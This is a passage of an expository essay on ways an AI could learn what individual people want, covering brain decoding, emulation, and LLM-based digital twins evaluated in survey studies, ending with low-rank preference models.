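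For *Semantic reconstruction of continuous language from non-invasive brain recordings* (2023), Tang and colleagues scanned three people while each listened to 16 hours of stories. They used the recordings to build a separate model for each person that predicts how that person's brain responds to a given passage. To decode a new recording, the program used a language model to propose next words and kept the wordings whose predicted response best matched the scan. The output often had the gist of the story but rarely its exact words. When one participant heard a speaker say she didn't have her driver's licence yet, the decoder produced a sentence about a woman who had not started to learn to drive. The word error rate was above 90%.

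Decoding required the participant's cooperation. A decoder built from other people's scans did little better than chance, and participants could defeat their own decoder by silently naming animals or telling themselves a different story.

Two of the same researchers have since reduced the scanner time a new person needs to about an hour. In *Semantic language decoding across participants and stimulus modalities*, Tang and Huth (2025) used long recordings from a few people as a reference and matched each new person's brain activity to those recordings. The new person could spend the hour watching silent films, so the method may suit people who have trouble understanding speech. Anyone being scanned must still stay motionless and pay attention.

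Meta's Brain2Qwerty gets closer to exact wording because the participants are typing. Lévy and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-to-Text Decoding*, recorded 35 volunteers as they typed sentences they had just memorised. With magnetoencephalography, which measures the brain's magnetic field in a shielded room, Brain2Qwerty got 32% of characters wrong on average, and 19% for the best participants. With the much cheaper electroencephalography, which uses electrodes on the scalp, it got 67% wrong. It often mistook a letter for one on a neighbouring key, which suggests it was partly reading finger movements.

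Error rates will probably fall, perhaps quickly. But a better decoder of this kind would only recover more accurately what the person heard, typed or tried to say. It needs hours of cooperation from someone who could usually have answered a question instead. It would add new information only if it could detect a preference the person had not put into words.

### Predicting choices and traits

*Neural Predictors of Purchases* (Knutson et al., 2007) scanned the brains of 26 people as they shopped. Each person saw a product, then its price, and then chose whether to buy it. Brain activity before the decision predicted the choice correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding the scans to what the shoppers said about the products improved the prediction only slightly.

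Genevsky, Yoon and Knutson (2017), in *When Brain Beats Behavior*, scanned 30 people while they decided whether to fund projects from a crowdfunding website. Activity in a brain region linked to reward modestly predicted which projects would later raise enough money from the public, while the participants' own choices did not. If this holds up widely, a small group's scans might contain information about what a larger population wants that the group's own answers miss. However, the study only covered projects funded by people online, and results from 30 participants are weak evidence about humanity as a whole.

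Other researchers try to predict lasting traits. *Neuroimaging-based prediction of mental traits* (Eickhoff and Langner, 2019) describes the usual method, in which researchers scan several hundred people, measure a trait such as altruism or intelligence, train a model to link the two, and test it on people the model has not seen. Eickhoff and Langner thought 0.70 was probably the highest correlation between predicted and actual scores then achievable for complex traits. Even that would account for only about half of the variation in scores between people (0.70 squared is 0.49).

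Part of the trouble is that neither measurement is steady. If r_b is the correlation between a person's brain measurements on two occasions, and r_t the same for the trait questionnaire, then the highest correlation we can expect between brain and trait is

√(r_b × r_t)

Elliott and colleagues (2020) pooled earlier studies in *What Is the Test-Retest Reliability of Common Task-Functional MRI Measures?* and found an average reliability of about 0.4. If those measures are used to predict scores on a good questionnaire, with a reliability of 0.8, the correlation can be at most √(0.4 × 0.8), or about 0.57. Even a perfect model would then explain only about a third of the differences in people's scores. Longer scans and better tasks raise this limit, but more computing on the same scans does not.

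Actual links are usually far below the ceiling. *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals* (Marek et al., 2022) combined three large datasets with about 50,000 people in all. The median correlation between a brain feature and a psychological measure was 0.01, and the largest one that replicated was 0.16. Small studies had reported much larger correlations because chance has a bigger effect in small samples. In a sample of 25 people, two unrelated measures will correlate at 0.4 or more, positively or negatively, about one time in twenty, so researchers who test many brain regions and publish the strongest link will often be reporting a chance result. A study needs about 2,200 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.06.

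Marek and colleagues' result is strong evidence against being able to infer Ana's politics from a ten-minute brain scan. It doesn't rule out strong effects within one person, where researchers compare a brain with itself under different conditions. Models that combine many brain features also do better than any single feature.

Eickhoff and Langner added that because brain scanning is expensive, it has to predict clearly better than alternatives such as smartphone data. Brain scans have trouble meeting that standard. They thought this kind of prediction was unlikely ever to be universally applicable, though it might be useful for particular questions where no other good information exists. Most people can say what they want from a dam, so that isn't one of those questions.

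### Scanning many people briefly or a few at length

A scanning programme has a limited number of hours to divide among its participants. In *Principles of intensive human neuroimaging*, Kupers, Knapen and colleagues call the two extremes wide and deep. A wide study scans a hundred people or more for a few hours each, while a deep one scans twenty or fewer for many hours each. In their own deep dataset, eight people each looked at 9,000 to 10,000 photographs over 30 to 40 sessions.

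Wide studies, which scan many people, are needed to measure differences between people, the subject of Marek and colleagues' finding. A detailed model of how one brain responds needs a deep study, with a lot of data from each person, because averaging across a group blurs the features that make each brain individual. Kupers and colleagues accept that deep studies are poorly suited to describing how a population varies. Predicting every individual's preferences would require a deep scan of each person. Tang and Huth's decoder partly avoids this by combining long recordings from a few people with a short session for everyone else, but so far it has only been used to decode language.

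Deep scanning is also expensive. *Lengthy scans yield detailed maps of individual brains* (Furfaro, 2017) describes a project that scanned ten adults for about fourteen and a half hours each: six hours of simple movements, at least five of rest, and three and a half of anatomical images. At the scanner's normal rate of about $600 an hour, that would cost about $8,700 per person. The researchers worked after midnight, when the price dropped to $50 an hour, but that discount depends on few other people wanting a scanner at that time.

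Nobody keeps an official count of the world's MRI scanners, but a common estimate is about 50,000, or around six for every million people. They are very unevenly spread. *Survey of Magnetic Resonance Imaging Availability in West Africa* (Ogbole et al., 2018) found 84 scanners for about 370 million people, or one for every 4.4 million. Nearly all of the world's scanners are in use for patients, so a scanning programme in Ana's valley would probably have to bring its own.

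People also have to agree to be scanned. Jarrett (2015), in *What kind of a person volunteers for a free brain scan?*, reports a study by Ganguli and colleagues, who had already collected health and mental test results from 1,982 people aged 65 or over. When the researchers offered them a free scan and a cash payment, 46.2% said outright that they weren't interested. Those who were open to it tended to be younger, male, better educated, married, employed, healthier and less depressed. The team scanned 48 of them and found the expected links between brain volume and mental performance, but fewer brain regions showed a link after the team reweighted the results to resemble the full group.

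Reweighting is sensible, but it worked here because the researchers already knew a lot about the people who refused. It also corrects only for the traits they had measured. If people who distrust hospitals also distrust governments that build dams, a scan-based estimate of support for the dam will be too high unless the researchers have also measured distrust. Researchers sometimes make the problem worse by deliberately selecting certain kinds of participants. Kupers and colleagues point out that researchers running deep studies often choose people who stay still, stay awake and give strong signals, which can leave out people whose minds work differently.

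Recruitment is even harder when a project needs to scan people while they are alive and study their brains after death. The Transmitter's *Recruitment issues jeopardize ambitious plan for human brain atlas* describes a project that needed six donors. Each had to have a terminal illness that did not affect the brain, live within three hours' drive of Seattle and be well enough for a half-hour scan. The team contacted hundreds of hospice workers and ran advertisements, but after two years it had two volunteers, both referred by the same cancer doctor.

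### What whole brain emulation would add

These methods all measure something about a brain, while whole brain emulation would aim to reproduce the brain itself. Zanichelli and colleagues contrast emulation with simulation, using the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model, a simulation, can imitate her style and opinions, but if an interviewer asks about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably make something up. An emulation would recall the memory or report that there was none, because it would work in the same way as the brain that wrote the diary. Digital twins built from interviews and questionnaires are also simulations, and can go wrong in the same way on questions far from their data.

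An emulation of Ana could therefore react to the reservoir map as she would, which no twin can do reliably. It could also reflect for fifty years, though under conditions someone else chose.

Emulating a brain would require a wiring map, chemical details that determine how each synapse behaves, and recordings from the living brain to set the remaining parameters. The recordings are the hardest part. Zanichelli and colleagues found that no technique has yet captured every signal of at least 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had its wiring diagram since 1986, but the best recordings cover about half of its neurons for a few minutes, and nobody has emulated it. Davy Deng, an MIT researcher interviewed by the McGovern Institute, concludes that a wiring diagram alone does not contain enough information.

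Cellular imaging reaches only the outer millimetre or so of a mouse's brain before the tissue scatters the light. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that anyone emulating a mouse will have to infer how neurons behave from their structure and chemistry. This might work, and researchers could test it on small animals first, but it is still unproven.

News reports can make this work look closer to finished than it is. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks, grooms and eats, and claimed the first emulation of a fly's brain in a simulated body. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* pointed out that the brain model was based on Berkeley's from 2024, and that the company had not released the new part connecting the brain to the body. Eon planned to emulate a mouse within two years. After the release of a male fly's wiring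 map, people posted videos of virtual flies playing computer games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined the code he could find and concluded that nobody has uploaded a fly. The creator of the fly that plays the music game Beat Saber had trained it heavily on one song, and the fly made little use of what it saw.

*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) names a lack of good experimental data as the main barrier to brain emulation. Computing power is a smaller obstacle. The Asimov Press essay describes a 2024 project at Fudan University that simulated 86 billion neurons, about as many as a human brain has, on 14,000 graphics processors. The simulation covered about five minutes of brain time and ran 120 times slower than real time. The researchers had to guess most of the wiring from an MRI scan of one researcher's brain, so there was no reason to expect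 the simulation to share that researcher's opinions.

Mapping a neuron cost about $16,500 in the first worm mapped and costs about $100 today in small animals. Schons calculates that the price would have to fall to one cent per neuron for a human wiring map to cost a billion dollars. Checking one mouse neuron by hand can take 40 hours, though a recent tool from Google has cut the human work about eightyfold.

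Schons and the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation?* both estimate that emulating a fly or zebrafish brain is three to eight years away. For the mouse, the McGovern Institute reports an estimate that the wiring map alone will take another 10 to 15 years. Schons's optimistic estimate for a first human emulation is the late 2040s, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars, but he says it could easily cost ten times as much and take 20 to 50 years longer. Viren Jain, who helped map the human fragment, said in 2024 that even a wiring map of a whole human brain was unlikely in the next few decades.

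AI could shorten these times, and it has already sped up the tracing of cells in images. Schons doubts that it will speed up the other steps as much, because chemistry and physics limit how fast tissue can be cut, stained and imaged. He may be underestimating what very capable AI could do in a laboratory. But an AI that could do decades of brain research in a few years would probably already be transformative, so it wouldn't help anyone who wants the answers before transformative AI arrives.

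Schons expects the first emulations to combine data from many individuals, so even a successful one would be a generic brain without the memories or character of Ana or any other particular person. He considers the feasibility of emulating a specific person even more speculative. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, an online analysis that draws mainly on the emulation report, doubts that emulations would reveal much about human values that people could not learn more cheaply from humans and language models. This seems right for present preferences. It is less obviously right for what people would want after long reflection, because neither interviews nor language models offer anything to check the answers against, but a generic brain would not settle what Ana would want either.

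### Whether an emulation would be a person

There is also an ethical objection to emulating people to consult them. If Ana's experiences depend on how her brain is organised, and an emulation has the same organisation, the emulation may have experiences too. It could be frightened or bored. Running it for fifty years of reflection might be a kind of imprisonment, and deleting it afterwards might be killing someone.

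The researchers in the McGovern interviews disagree about how seriously to take brain emulation. Catherine Liang thinks it may become possible if consciousness depends mainly on how the brain is organised, and she warns about consent, ownership and the legal rights of digital minds. Caitlin Lienkaemper accepts that a detailed simulation could in theory be conscious, but says there is no agreed way to measure consciousness, and that a measure valid for human brains might not work for machines. Alan Jasanoff doubts that we can explain experience, as we can digestion, by breaking it into simpler parts.

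In *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014), Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the 2008 roadmap for emulation, proposed the cautious rule of assuming that an emulation may have the same mental properties as the original and treating it accordingly. This would be a minor constraint on emulating a fly, but for a person it would rule out most of what makes emulation attractive for studying preferences, such as running many copies under different conditions, restarting them and comparing their answers. Ana could consent before the scan, but she could hardly consent for the copy, who would have her memories and a different future.

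The objection is weaker for cruder models. Few people think that a language model given Ana's answers to forty questions is a second Ana. But the features that might make an emulation a person are largely the ones that would make its answers useful, so it is hard to remove those features and still get useful answers.

A copy would also soon have wishes of its own. The emulated Ana has no field to lose and might care far more about staying switched on than about any dam. An AI that acted on what everyone wants would have to decide whether to count her wishes too.

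## Experiments that predict individuals from interviews and questionnaires

A digital twin can imitate Ana without measuring her brain. Two large experiments with twins seem to contradict each other. In one, twins given an interview and some questionnaires closed about two-thirds of the gap between guessing people's answers and predicting them as consistently as people repeat their own. In the other, twins given more than 500 answers per person were barely more accurate than twins given only a few facts such as age and income.

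### Twins built from two-hour interviews

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) report the more encouraging result in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. In a 2026 revision, they ran the twins on Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 5.5.

Researchers recruited 1,052 US adults, with quotas for age, gender, race, region, education and party. An AI interviewer spoke with each of them for about two hours, using a script from the American Voices Project, an earlier study of life in the United States. It first asked for the participant's life story, then moved on to social topics such as race and experiences of arrest. It also generated its own follow-up questions, about 82 per interview. If a participant mentioned enjoying nature as a child in New Hampshire, for example, it might ask which trails they had liked. Participants spoke about 6,500 words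 each on average.

The participants then filled in the General Social Survey (GSS), which has tracked Americans' opinions and circumstances since 1972. They also took a personality test, played five games for real money and took part in five psychology experiments. Repeating everything except the interview two weeks later showed how consistent the participants were.

Park and colleagues made several twins of each participant. One received only demographic facts, such as age, race and politics, while others received the interview, the survey answers or both. To keep the twins from looking up answers, they dropped 27 GSS questions that overlapped with the interview script and never gave a twin the participant's answer to the question it had to predict. On the remaining 150 questions, they counted a match only when the twin and the participant chose the same option.

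| Source of the prediction | Answers matched |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The sample's commonest answer, for everybody | 59.3% |
| Twin with demographics | 60.4% |
| Twin with survey answers | 69.3% |
| Twin with the interview | 69.4% |
| Twin with interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| Fine-tuned model with interview and survey answers | 75.2% |
| The participant, two weeks later | 79.5% |

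Predictions from demographics were only about one percentage point more accurate than giving everybody the most common answer. Predictions from the interview and surveys together were 13.5 points more accurate than that baseline, which is two-thirds of the gap between it and the participants' own consistency. Dividing the 72.8% accuracy of these predictions by the participants' 79.5% consistency gives a more impressive figure, 92%, but this should be reported beside the 75% that the baseline scores by the same calculation.

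Fine-tuning means training a model further on examples of one task. Park and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller model on other participants' interviews, surveys and answers to the target questions, then tested it on people it had not seen. The same training with demographics alone reached only 62.2%, so most of the gain depended on information about the individual. Fine-tuning requires many people's answers to the exact question. Opus 5.5 made its predictions without such answers, so it could be used on a question that nobody has answered yet, such as one about a dam not yet proposed.

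The interviews contained the answer to about one scored question in ten, and some basis for inferring the answer to about another four in ten. For example, a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. For the other half, the twin had little information except what similar people tend to say.

Richer data also improved predictions of personality. On a five-point scale, twins given only demographic data missed participants' trait scores by 0.65 on average, no better than predicting the sample's average for everyone. Twins given interviews and surveys missed by 0.47. The participants' own scores changed by 0.30 in two weeks.

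Adding interviews and surveys did not help with the money games, where participants made choices such as how much of a sum to share with someone else. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.27 for demographic twins and 0.29 for twins with interviews and surveys. Predicting the average choice for everybody gave an error of 0.28. Participants differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21, so there was some room for improvement, though not much.

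Of the study's measures, the games come closest to testing revealed preference. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may bring out the values people express but not how they act on them when money or reputation is at stake. If so, an interview might predict what Ana tells a pollster about the dam better than it predicts the price she would accept for her field.

The participants were easier to reach than most people. Everyone in the sample had completed a long interview in English and returned two weeks later, whereas 28% of those who finished the first round did not return. Only 2.3% had not finished high school, compared with a target of 10.6%. Park and colleagues registered their core measures in advance but added the survey twins, the combined twins and the fine-tuned models later. Three of the researchers have since co-founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of people,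 and a fourth holds shares in it.

### Nineteen studies with new questions

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) report a discouraging result in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They used Twin-2K-500, a public dataset in which Toubia and colleagues (2025) collected 2,058 Americans' answers to over 500 questions about their personality, thinking skills, attitudes to money and much else. Each person spent almost two and a half hours answering, about as much time as Park's participants gave. Toubia and colleagues' first test of digital twins built from these answers was promising. The twins were 72% accurate, which is 88% of the consistency people showed when they answered the same questions again.

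Peng and colleagues invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies, and 1,784 did. The studies measured 164 outcomes, including how willing people were to share a particular article and how likely they were to apply for a particular job. The twins ran on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model. Each twin received all of one person's earlier answers, then the same new questions that person answered.

The researchers scored each answer by how close it came:

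accuracy = 1 − |person's answer − twin's answer| / range of the scale

If someone answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin answers 6, the twin scores 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83. Random answers scored 0.629 on average. A model with no information about the person scored 0.734, demographic twins 0.746, and twins with all 500 answers 0.748. The difference between the last two was small enough that it could be due to chance.

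Peng and colleagues also calculated a correlation for each outcome, which shows whether people who gave higher answers had twins that did too. It averaged 0.197 for the full twins and 0.145 for the demographic ones, so the 500 answers helped a little to tell people apart. A correlation of 0.2 accounts for about 4% of the variation between people, and Peng and colleagues liken it to the correlation between height and intelligence.

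### How a twin can be accurate and know nothing about anyone

Twins can score 0.75 and still reveal little about individuals. Suppose four villagers rate the importance of protecting farmland on a scale of 1 to 7, and researchers use two sets of twins to predict their ratings.

| | Real answer | Twins that all answer 5 | Twins that answer two points too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6 | 5 | 4 |
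| Boris | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Clara | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| David | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Accuracy | | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| Correlation with real answers | | 0 | 1 |

The twins that all answer 5 are off by half a point on average, which Peng's formula converts to an accuracy of 0.92, but they don't show who cares more than whom. The correlation is undefined when every twin gives the same answer, and Peng and colleagues count it as zero. The twins that answer two points too low never match anyone's answer, but they rank all four people correctly.

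A planner who needs only the village average should use the twins that answer 5. The twins with low answers would be better for deciding whose land to protect first, and a few real answers would be enough to show that those twins' answers need two points added.

Something similar happened in one of Peng's studies, which measured how much people felt a lack of control. Replacing demographics with full answers raised the correlation from 0.11 to 0.56, but accuracy only from 0.89 to 0.91.

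### Why the two experiments disagree

The most likely reason is that Park's questions were much closer to the information used to build the twins. Park's survey twins predicted one GSS answer from other GSS answers, and an interview about someone's life naturally touches on the family, work and beliefs that the GSS covers. Many of Peng's questions were new, whereas the GSS is decades old and social scientists have written about it at length, so a language model's training data contains a lot of evidence about which GSS opinions go together.

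Peng's own data show that familiarity matters. People tend to stay with whatever option they get by default. The twins showed this effect strongly in a famous experiment, but not in a newly designed one. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, which Morris, Leff and Enns wrote for the polling company Verasight, reports a similar pattern. The twins in that study came within 2.1 percentage points of a real poll on approval of President Trump, but were up to 12.8 points off on newer or less prominent questions. Verasight earns its money from polls of real people, so it has a financial interest in twins doing poorly, as Simile does in their doing well.

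The two accuracy figures also come from different scales. Random guessing scores 35% when only exact matches count, as in Park's study, and 63% under Peng's formula, which gives partial credit for near misses. The higher baseline leaves less room for methods to differ, but that cannot fully explain why personal information added only 1.4 points in Peng's study. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) used a similar formula on German data and found that personal information added up to 10.8 points compared with a model given none.

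Correlations can mislead too, because researchers calculate them in two ways. Ana may rate honesty 7 and wealth 3, as nearly everyone in her village does. A twin that gives those ratings for everybody will correlate perfectly with Ana across the questions, even though it can't distinguish her from Boris. Calculating the correlation across people on a single question shows whether a twin can tell them apart. Peng and colleagues calculated it across people, and point out that the 2024 version of Park's study calculated it across questions.

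Correlations across questions can be much higher than correlations across people. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) ran newer models on Twin-2K-500 and found medium to large correlations across questions. Most correlations across people were below 0.30, and in about half of the tasks they were no better than chance. Similarly, in Park's personality results, the demographic twins' correlation with participants' five trait scores was 0.73, even though their average error was no smaller than if everyone had been given the same scores.

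Better models make less difference than one might expect. Peng and colleagues tried GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and others, and their highest correlation from any set-up was 0.232. The best of Zhang and Ma's models scored 72.0% on the original Twin-2K-500 test, almost exactly what Toubia and colleagues had reported. Neither Peng's group nor Zhang and Ma tested Opus 5.5, which might do better.

A further check suggests that the 500 answers contain little information about Peng's outcomes. The researchers trained a conventional statistical model on other participants' answers to the same question it had to predict. Even with 650 people in the training data, its correlation stayed below 0.29. The twins, which were given no one's answers to the new questions, did as well as that model did with about 180 people, so they were making fairly good use of the limited information they had. Some of what they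 missed may also be unpredictable, since someone's rating of an article she has seen once probably depends partly on her mood.

Park's result is therefore real but narrower than it looks. Twins can predict a person's answers to questions similar to ones that person has already answered. Most questions a very powerful AI might need to ask people, such as how to share out a new kind of wealth, will be very different from any on existing questionnaires.

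### Errors that do not cancel out

Twins tend to err in the same direction, so their mistakes about individuals don't fully cancel out over a population. Park and colleagues measured eight distortions that earlier researchers had reported.

| Distortion | Twins with demographics | Twins with interview and surveys | Real participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in a question's mean, in standard deviations | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 |
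| Spread of answers, relative to participants | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Distance between the distributions of answers, in answer options | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Average correlation between two questions | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Share of all variation that lies along one dimension | 43% | 24% | 14% |
| Average correlation between attitudes and ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Size of experimental effects, relative to participants | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 |
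| Excess rationality in the money games | 0.042 | 0.043 | 0.013 |

Interviews and surveys closed roughly half of the gap on the first seven measures and none of it on the last. The fine-tuned model closed a median of 69% of the gap across all eight, but none of the distortions disappeared.

The narrow spread is a particular problem for coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which would act only where people's wishes agree, because an AI that consulted the twins would overestimate agreement. Suppose that ratings of some plan from 1 to 7 follow a bell curve with an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 1.5. About 9% of people would then rate it below 3. Among twins with the right average but 70% of the real spread, the share would be about 3%, and among twins with 87% of the spread, about 6%. In a population of eight billion, using the twins with 70% of the spread would miss some 500 million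 opponents.

Twins are also too consistent in their politics. A twin's opinions are easier to predict from one another than a real person's are. A conservative farmer who wants strict rules against river pollution might have a twin that shares all his views except that one. Tallying twins' opinions would therefore make society look more divided into camps than it is, and would hide compromises that people in different camps could support.

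Stereotyping is closely related. On a scale from 0 to 1, the answers of Peng's full twins differed by 0.252 on average from the real people's answers, but by only 0.132 from the stereotype, meaning the answers of twins given only the same demographics. The five hundred answers given to each full twin had therefore moved it only a short way from the stereotype. Park and colleagues ran a similar test with Opus 5.5. Twins given only a short paragraph by the participant still leaned clearly towards the stereotype. Twins given interviews and surveys agreed with the participant more often than with the stereotype, but only by 3.6 percentage points.

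They also compared the twins with a generic twin given no information about anyone. Demographic twins matched the generic twin on 75% of answers and the real person on 61%. Twins given interviews and surveys matched the generic twin on 64% and the real person on 73%. This is the best evidence that rich data can make a twin resemble a particular person, at least on GSS questions.

The twins in Peng's study were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. Richer data mostly fixed this in Park's study. The gap in accuracy between the best- and worst-predicted political groups fell from 7.9 points to 5.2, the same as the gap in how consistently those groups answered when asked twice.

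Some of the twins' errors seem to come from the language model's own biases. Peng's twins gave answers that were more trusting of other people and more accepting of hiring by algorithm than those of the people they modelled, and they rated online advertising as less intrusive. Park and colleagues found almost no bias to the left or the right, but a test of partisanship would not detect a bias towards technology. Such a bias is a problem when using twins to find out what people want from AI.

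In Park's five experiments, twins reacted to a change in the situation several times more strongly than people did. They correctly predicted which experiments had larger effects, with a correlation of 0.92, but over only five cases. The exaggeration matters for the shortest of Yudkowsky's extrapolations, which is telling someone a fact and seeing whether she changes her mind. If Ana's twin were shown the map of the reservoir, it might turn against the dam for the right reason and still overstate how likely Ana is to do so.

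Excessive rationality is the most persistent distortion. Zhang and Ma's twins often answered with a language model's knowledge rather than a typical person's. When asked to estimate the number of African countries after seeing a misleading number, the twins from three of the models gave the correct answer, 54, more than 90% of the time. In a standard puzzle about vaccination, roughly 45% of people typically refuse a vaccine because it could do harm, even if refusing is riskier. Across five models, between 0.2% and 9.4% of twins refused.

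A twin that is better informed and more logical than its owner may not be a step towards CEV, which asks what people would want if they knew more. The corrections come from the language model, and nobody has checked that the person would accept them. Some of the people who refuse the vaccine are probably miscalculating. Others may sincerely think it worse to cause a harm than to allow one, in which case the twin has replaced their moral view with a different one. Peng and colleagues suggest that twins might be more useful as well-informed advisers than as copies.

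### Other countries and longer periods

Most published twins are of Americans, so the European tests of 2026 are valuable. Kinzinger and Hartmann used the Socio-Economic Panel, which has interviewed German households since 1984. They built twins of 500 participants from up to 766 answers each and tested them on 183 other questions from the same year. The best accuracy was 78.8%, and the best correlation across people was 0.59, three times Peng's figure. They used three fairly small models that anyone can download.

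This result is less impressive as a test of preferences because of the questions used. Kinzinger and Hartmann chose the 183 questions at random from the same pool as the rest, so the twins had already received answers to questions closely related to many of them. Only about seven of the 183 concerned attitudes, values or personality, while the others covered topics such as jobs, housing, income and migration. Predicting a missing detail about someone's flat from dozens of other details about it is useful to a market researcher, but it falls short of predicting what the tenant wants.

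In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) set a harder test with a long-running panel of Dutch households. They built twins from answers that people had given before 2023 and had them predict the same people's answers from 2023 on. In the main test, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 matched 47.8% of the answers with no personal information. Background facts about the person raised this to 50.7%, and a summary of the person's earlier answers plus the most relevant of those answers raised it to 53.1%. The best result from any model was 53.6%.

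The Dutch twins were better at reproducing the distribution of answers than at matching individuals' answers. They did best where most people gave similar answers and worst with people whose answers were unusual. Jia and colleagues also grouped the real participants and the twins separately by how similar their answers were, and the two groupings had almost nothing in common. In the main test, the earlier answers came from one-off surveys and the later ones from the panel's regular questionnaires. The topics therefore changed along with the date, so the low scores do not show how fast preferences change.

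Zhang and Ma tested the effect of time more directly, using a panel that followed people through the COVID-19 pandemic. They told the models the date, the state of the pandemic or the day's events, and sometimes made this information false. This made almost no difference for most models. DeepSeek V4-Flash's accuracy stayed between 76.5% and 77.0%. Either people's answers depended little on the news, or the models could recognise the events but not predict how they would affect a given person. In both cases, the study provides no evidence that a twin made today could be updated in ten years just by giving it a description of the world at that time.

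Differences between cultures look even harder to capture. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) compares models with people on a well-known map that places countries by their values. When models were told to answer as a "typical person", their answers fell among those of Catholic Europe. Naming a country in the instructions only partly corrected this, and the simulated citizens differed from one another much less than real ones do. Zhang and Ma compared texts that people and digital twins wrote in English and Chinese. Twins given more personal information chose topics closer to those people wrote about, but differences in language and individual character remained.

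These results don't show how well twins would work for the large part of humanity whose language and way of life hardly appear in the models' training data. Twins of these people would have less general knowledge to draw on and would need more information from each person.

### How much of the interview the twins needed

Park and colleagues tested shorter interviews by deleting a random 80% of each transcript, equivalent to 96 of the 120 minutes. Accuracy on the GSS fell from 69.4% to 67.1%. Using about 1,300 of the participant's 6,500 words therefore preserved 6.7 of the 9 percentage points by which the full interview was more accurate than demographics.

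This helps anyone who hopes to cover a large population, since time is one of the main constraints. It also suggests that a longer conversation of the same kind would not close the remaining gap. Adding the surveys to the full interview raised accuracy by 3.4 points, more than the last 96 minutes of the interview did. The interviews were more useful for questions about background and work, and the surveys for questions about attitudes.

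A random fifth of a two-hour interview differs from a real 24-minute interview, though. The surviving passages still came from all over the conversation, including answers to follow-up questions that depended on what the person had said before. A real short interview would have to skip subjects, but its designers could choose the most informative questions. Park's test cannot show which of these differences would matter more.

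It also measures an average over 150 ordinary questions, so losing the details that distinguish Ana from her neighbours may barely change the score. She might mention her lower field in only one sentence of a two-hour interview. Deleting 80% of the transcript would probably remove that sentence, which would hardly affect her twin's GSS score but would greatly affect any decision about the dam.

When Park and colleagues replaced the interview transcripts with bullet-point summaries, accuracy was still 68.7%, so the twins relied mainly on facts and little on how people talked. Evidence on summarizing questionnaires is less clear. Peng and colleagues found that a summary worked about as well as the full answers at a tenth of the length, but *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026) reports that the original Twin-2K-500 work found a summary did worse.

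The relevance of the data about a person seems to matter more than the amount. Zhang and Ma had digital twins fill in a personality test, and twins given a selection of the person's closely related answers did nearly as well as twins given everything known about the person. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) describes a system built on the same idea, which searches the person's earlier answers for evidence relevant to each new question.

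This may explain why the German twins needed much more than a fifth of their data. Kinzinger and Hartmann added 728 questions to the demographic facts in four equal batches. The first batch barely improved accuracy, the second and third brought most of the gain, and the last added a little more. The test covered ten areas of life, and an answer about someone's heating does little to predict their job. Choosing the questions on which people differed most worked no better than choosing at random.

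Even a large amount of text can be almost useless for predicting a person's answers if it covers the wrong subjects. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, gave four models people's Facebook posts and had them fill in a personality test as each person. Neither including the posts nor adding more of them consistently improved the predictions. For people with very high or very low scores, the models often stayed near the middle of the scale. These were older models, including GPT-4, and newer ones might predict better from the same posts. But an interviewer can still ask about relevant subjects that people don't choose to post about.

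## Experiments on how few questions are enough, and whether people endorse the result

Few people would sit through a two-hour interview to get a chatbot that suits them better, so developers have studied how few answers a system needs to predict one person's preferences. Most of their experiments are about taste in chatbot replies, such as long or short, formal or friendly, but the same mathematics would apply to choices such as whether to build a dam.

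### From choices to scores

In the usual set-up, a person sees two options and picks one. The standard way to learn from such choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every option a score, s. The chance of choosing A over B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B)))

If the scores are equal, the chance of choosing A is 50%. It rises to 73% if A leads by 1 and 95% if A leads by 3. This is the Boltzmann formula for two options, with β absorbed into the scores. A computer finds the scores by searching for the values that make people's actual choices most likely. No set of scores can reproduce circular preferences like Ana's.

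Companies that train language models usually fit a single scoring function, called a reward model, to everyone's choices together. In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) point out that when 51% of people prefer one reply and 49% the other, a system that always gives the majority's reply disappoints 49% of people. Training a separate reward model for each person would avoid this, but each model typically takes thousands of comparisons, far more than anyone will make for a chatbot.

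### A few weights per person

A low-rank preference model gets round this by assuming that people differ in only a few ways. It describes every option by k features, f₁ to f_k, which are the same for everybody, and every person by k weights, which say how much that person cares about each feature. Person i's score for option x is

s_i(x) = w_i1 × f₁(x) + … + w_ik × f_k(x)

Suppose a thousand villagers could each have an opinion on 10,000 possible plans, for a total of ten million scores. A model with three features needs 30,000 numbers to describe the plans and 3,000 to describe the villagers, and each additional villager adds only three more. Recommender systems have long used the same idea.

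Learning the features takes the most data, since it requires choices from many people. The computer finds whichever features best explain who chose what, so nobody has to name them in advance. For a new person, it keeps the features fixed and estimates only that person's weights.

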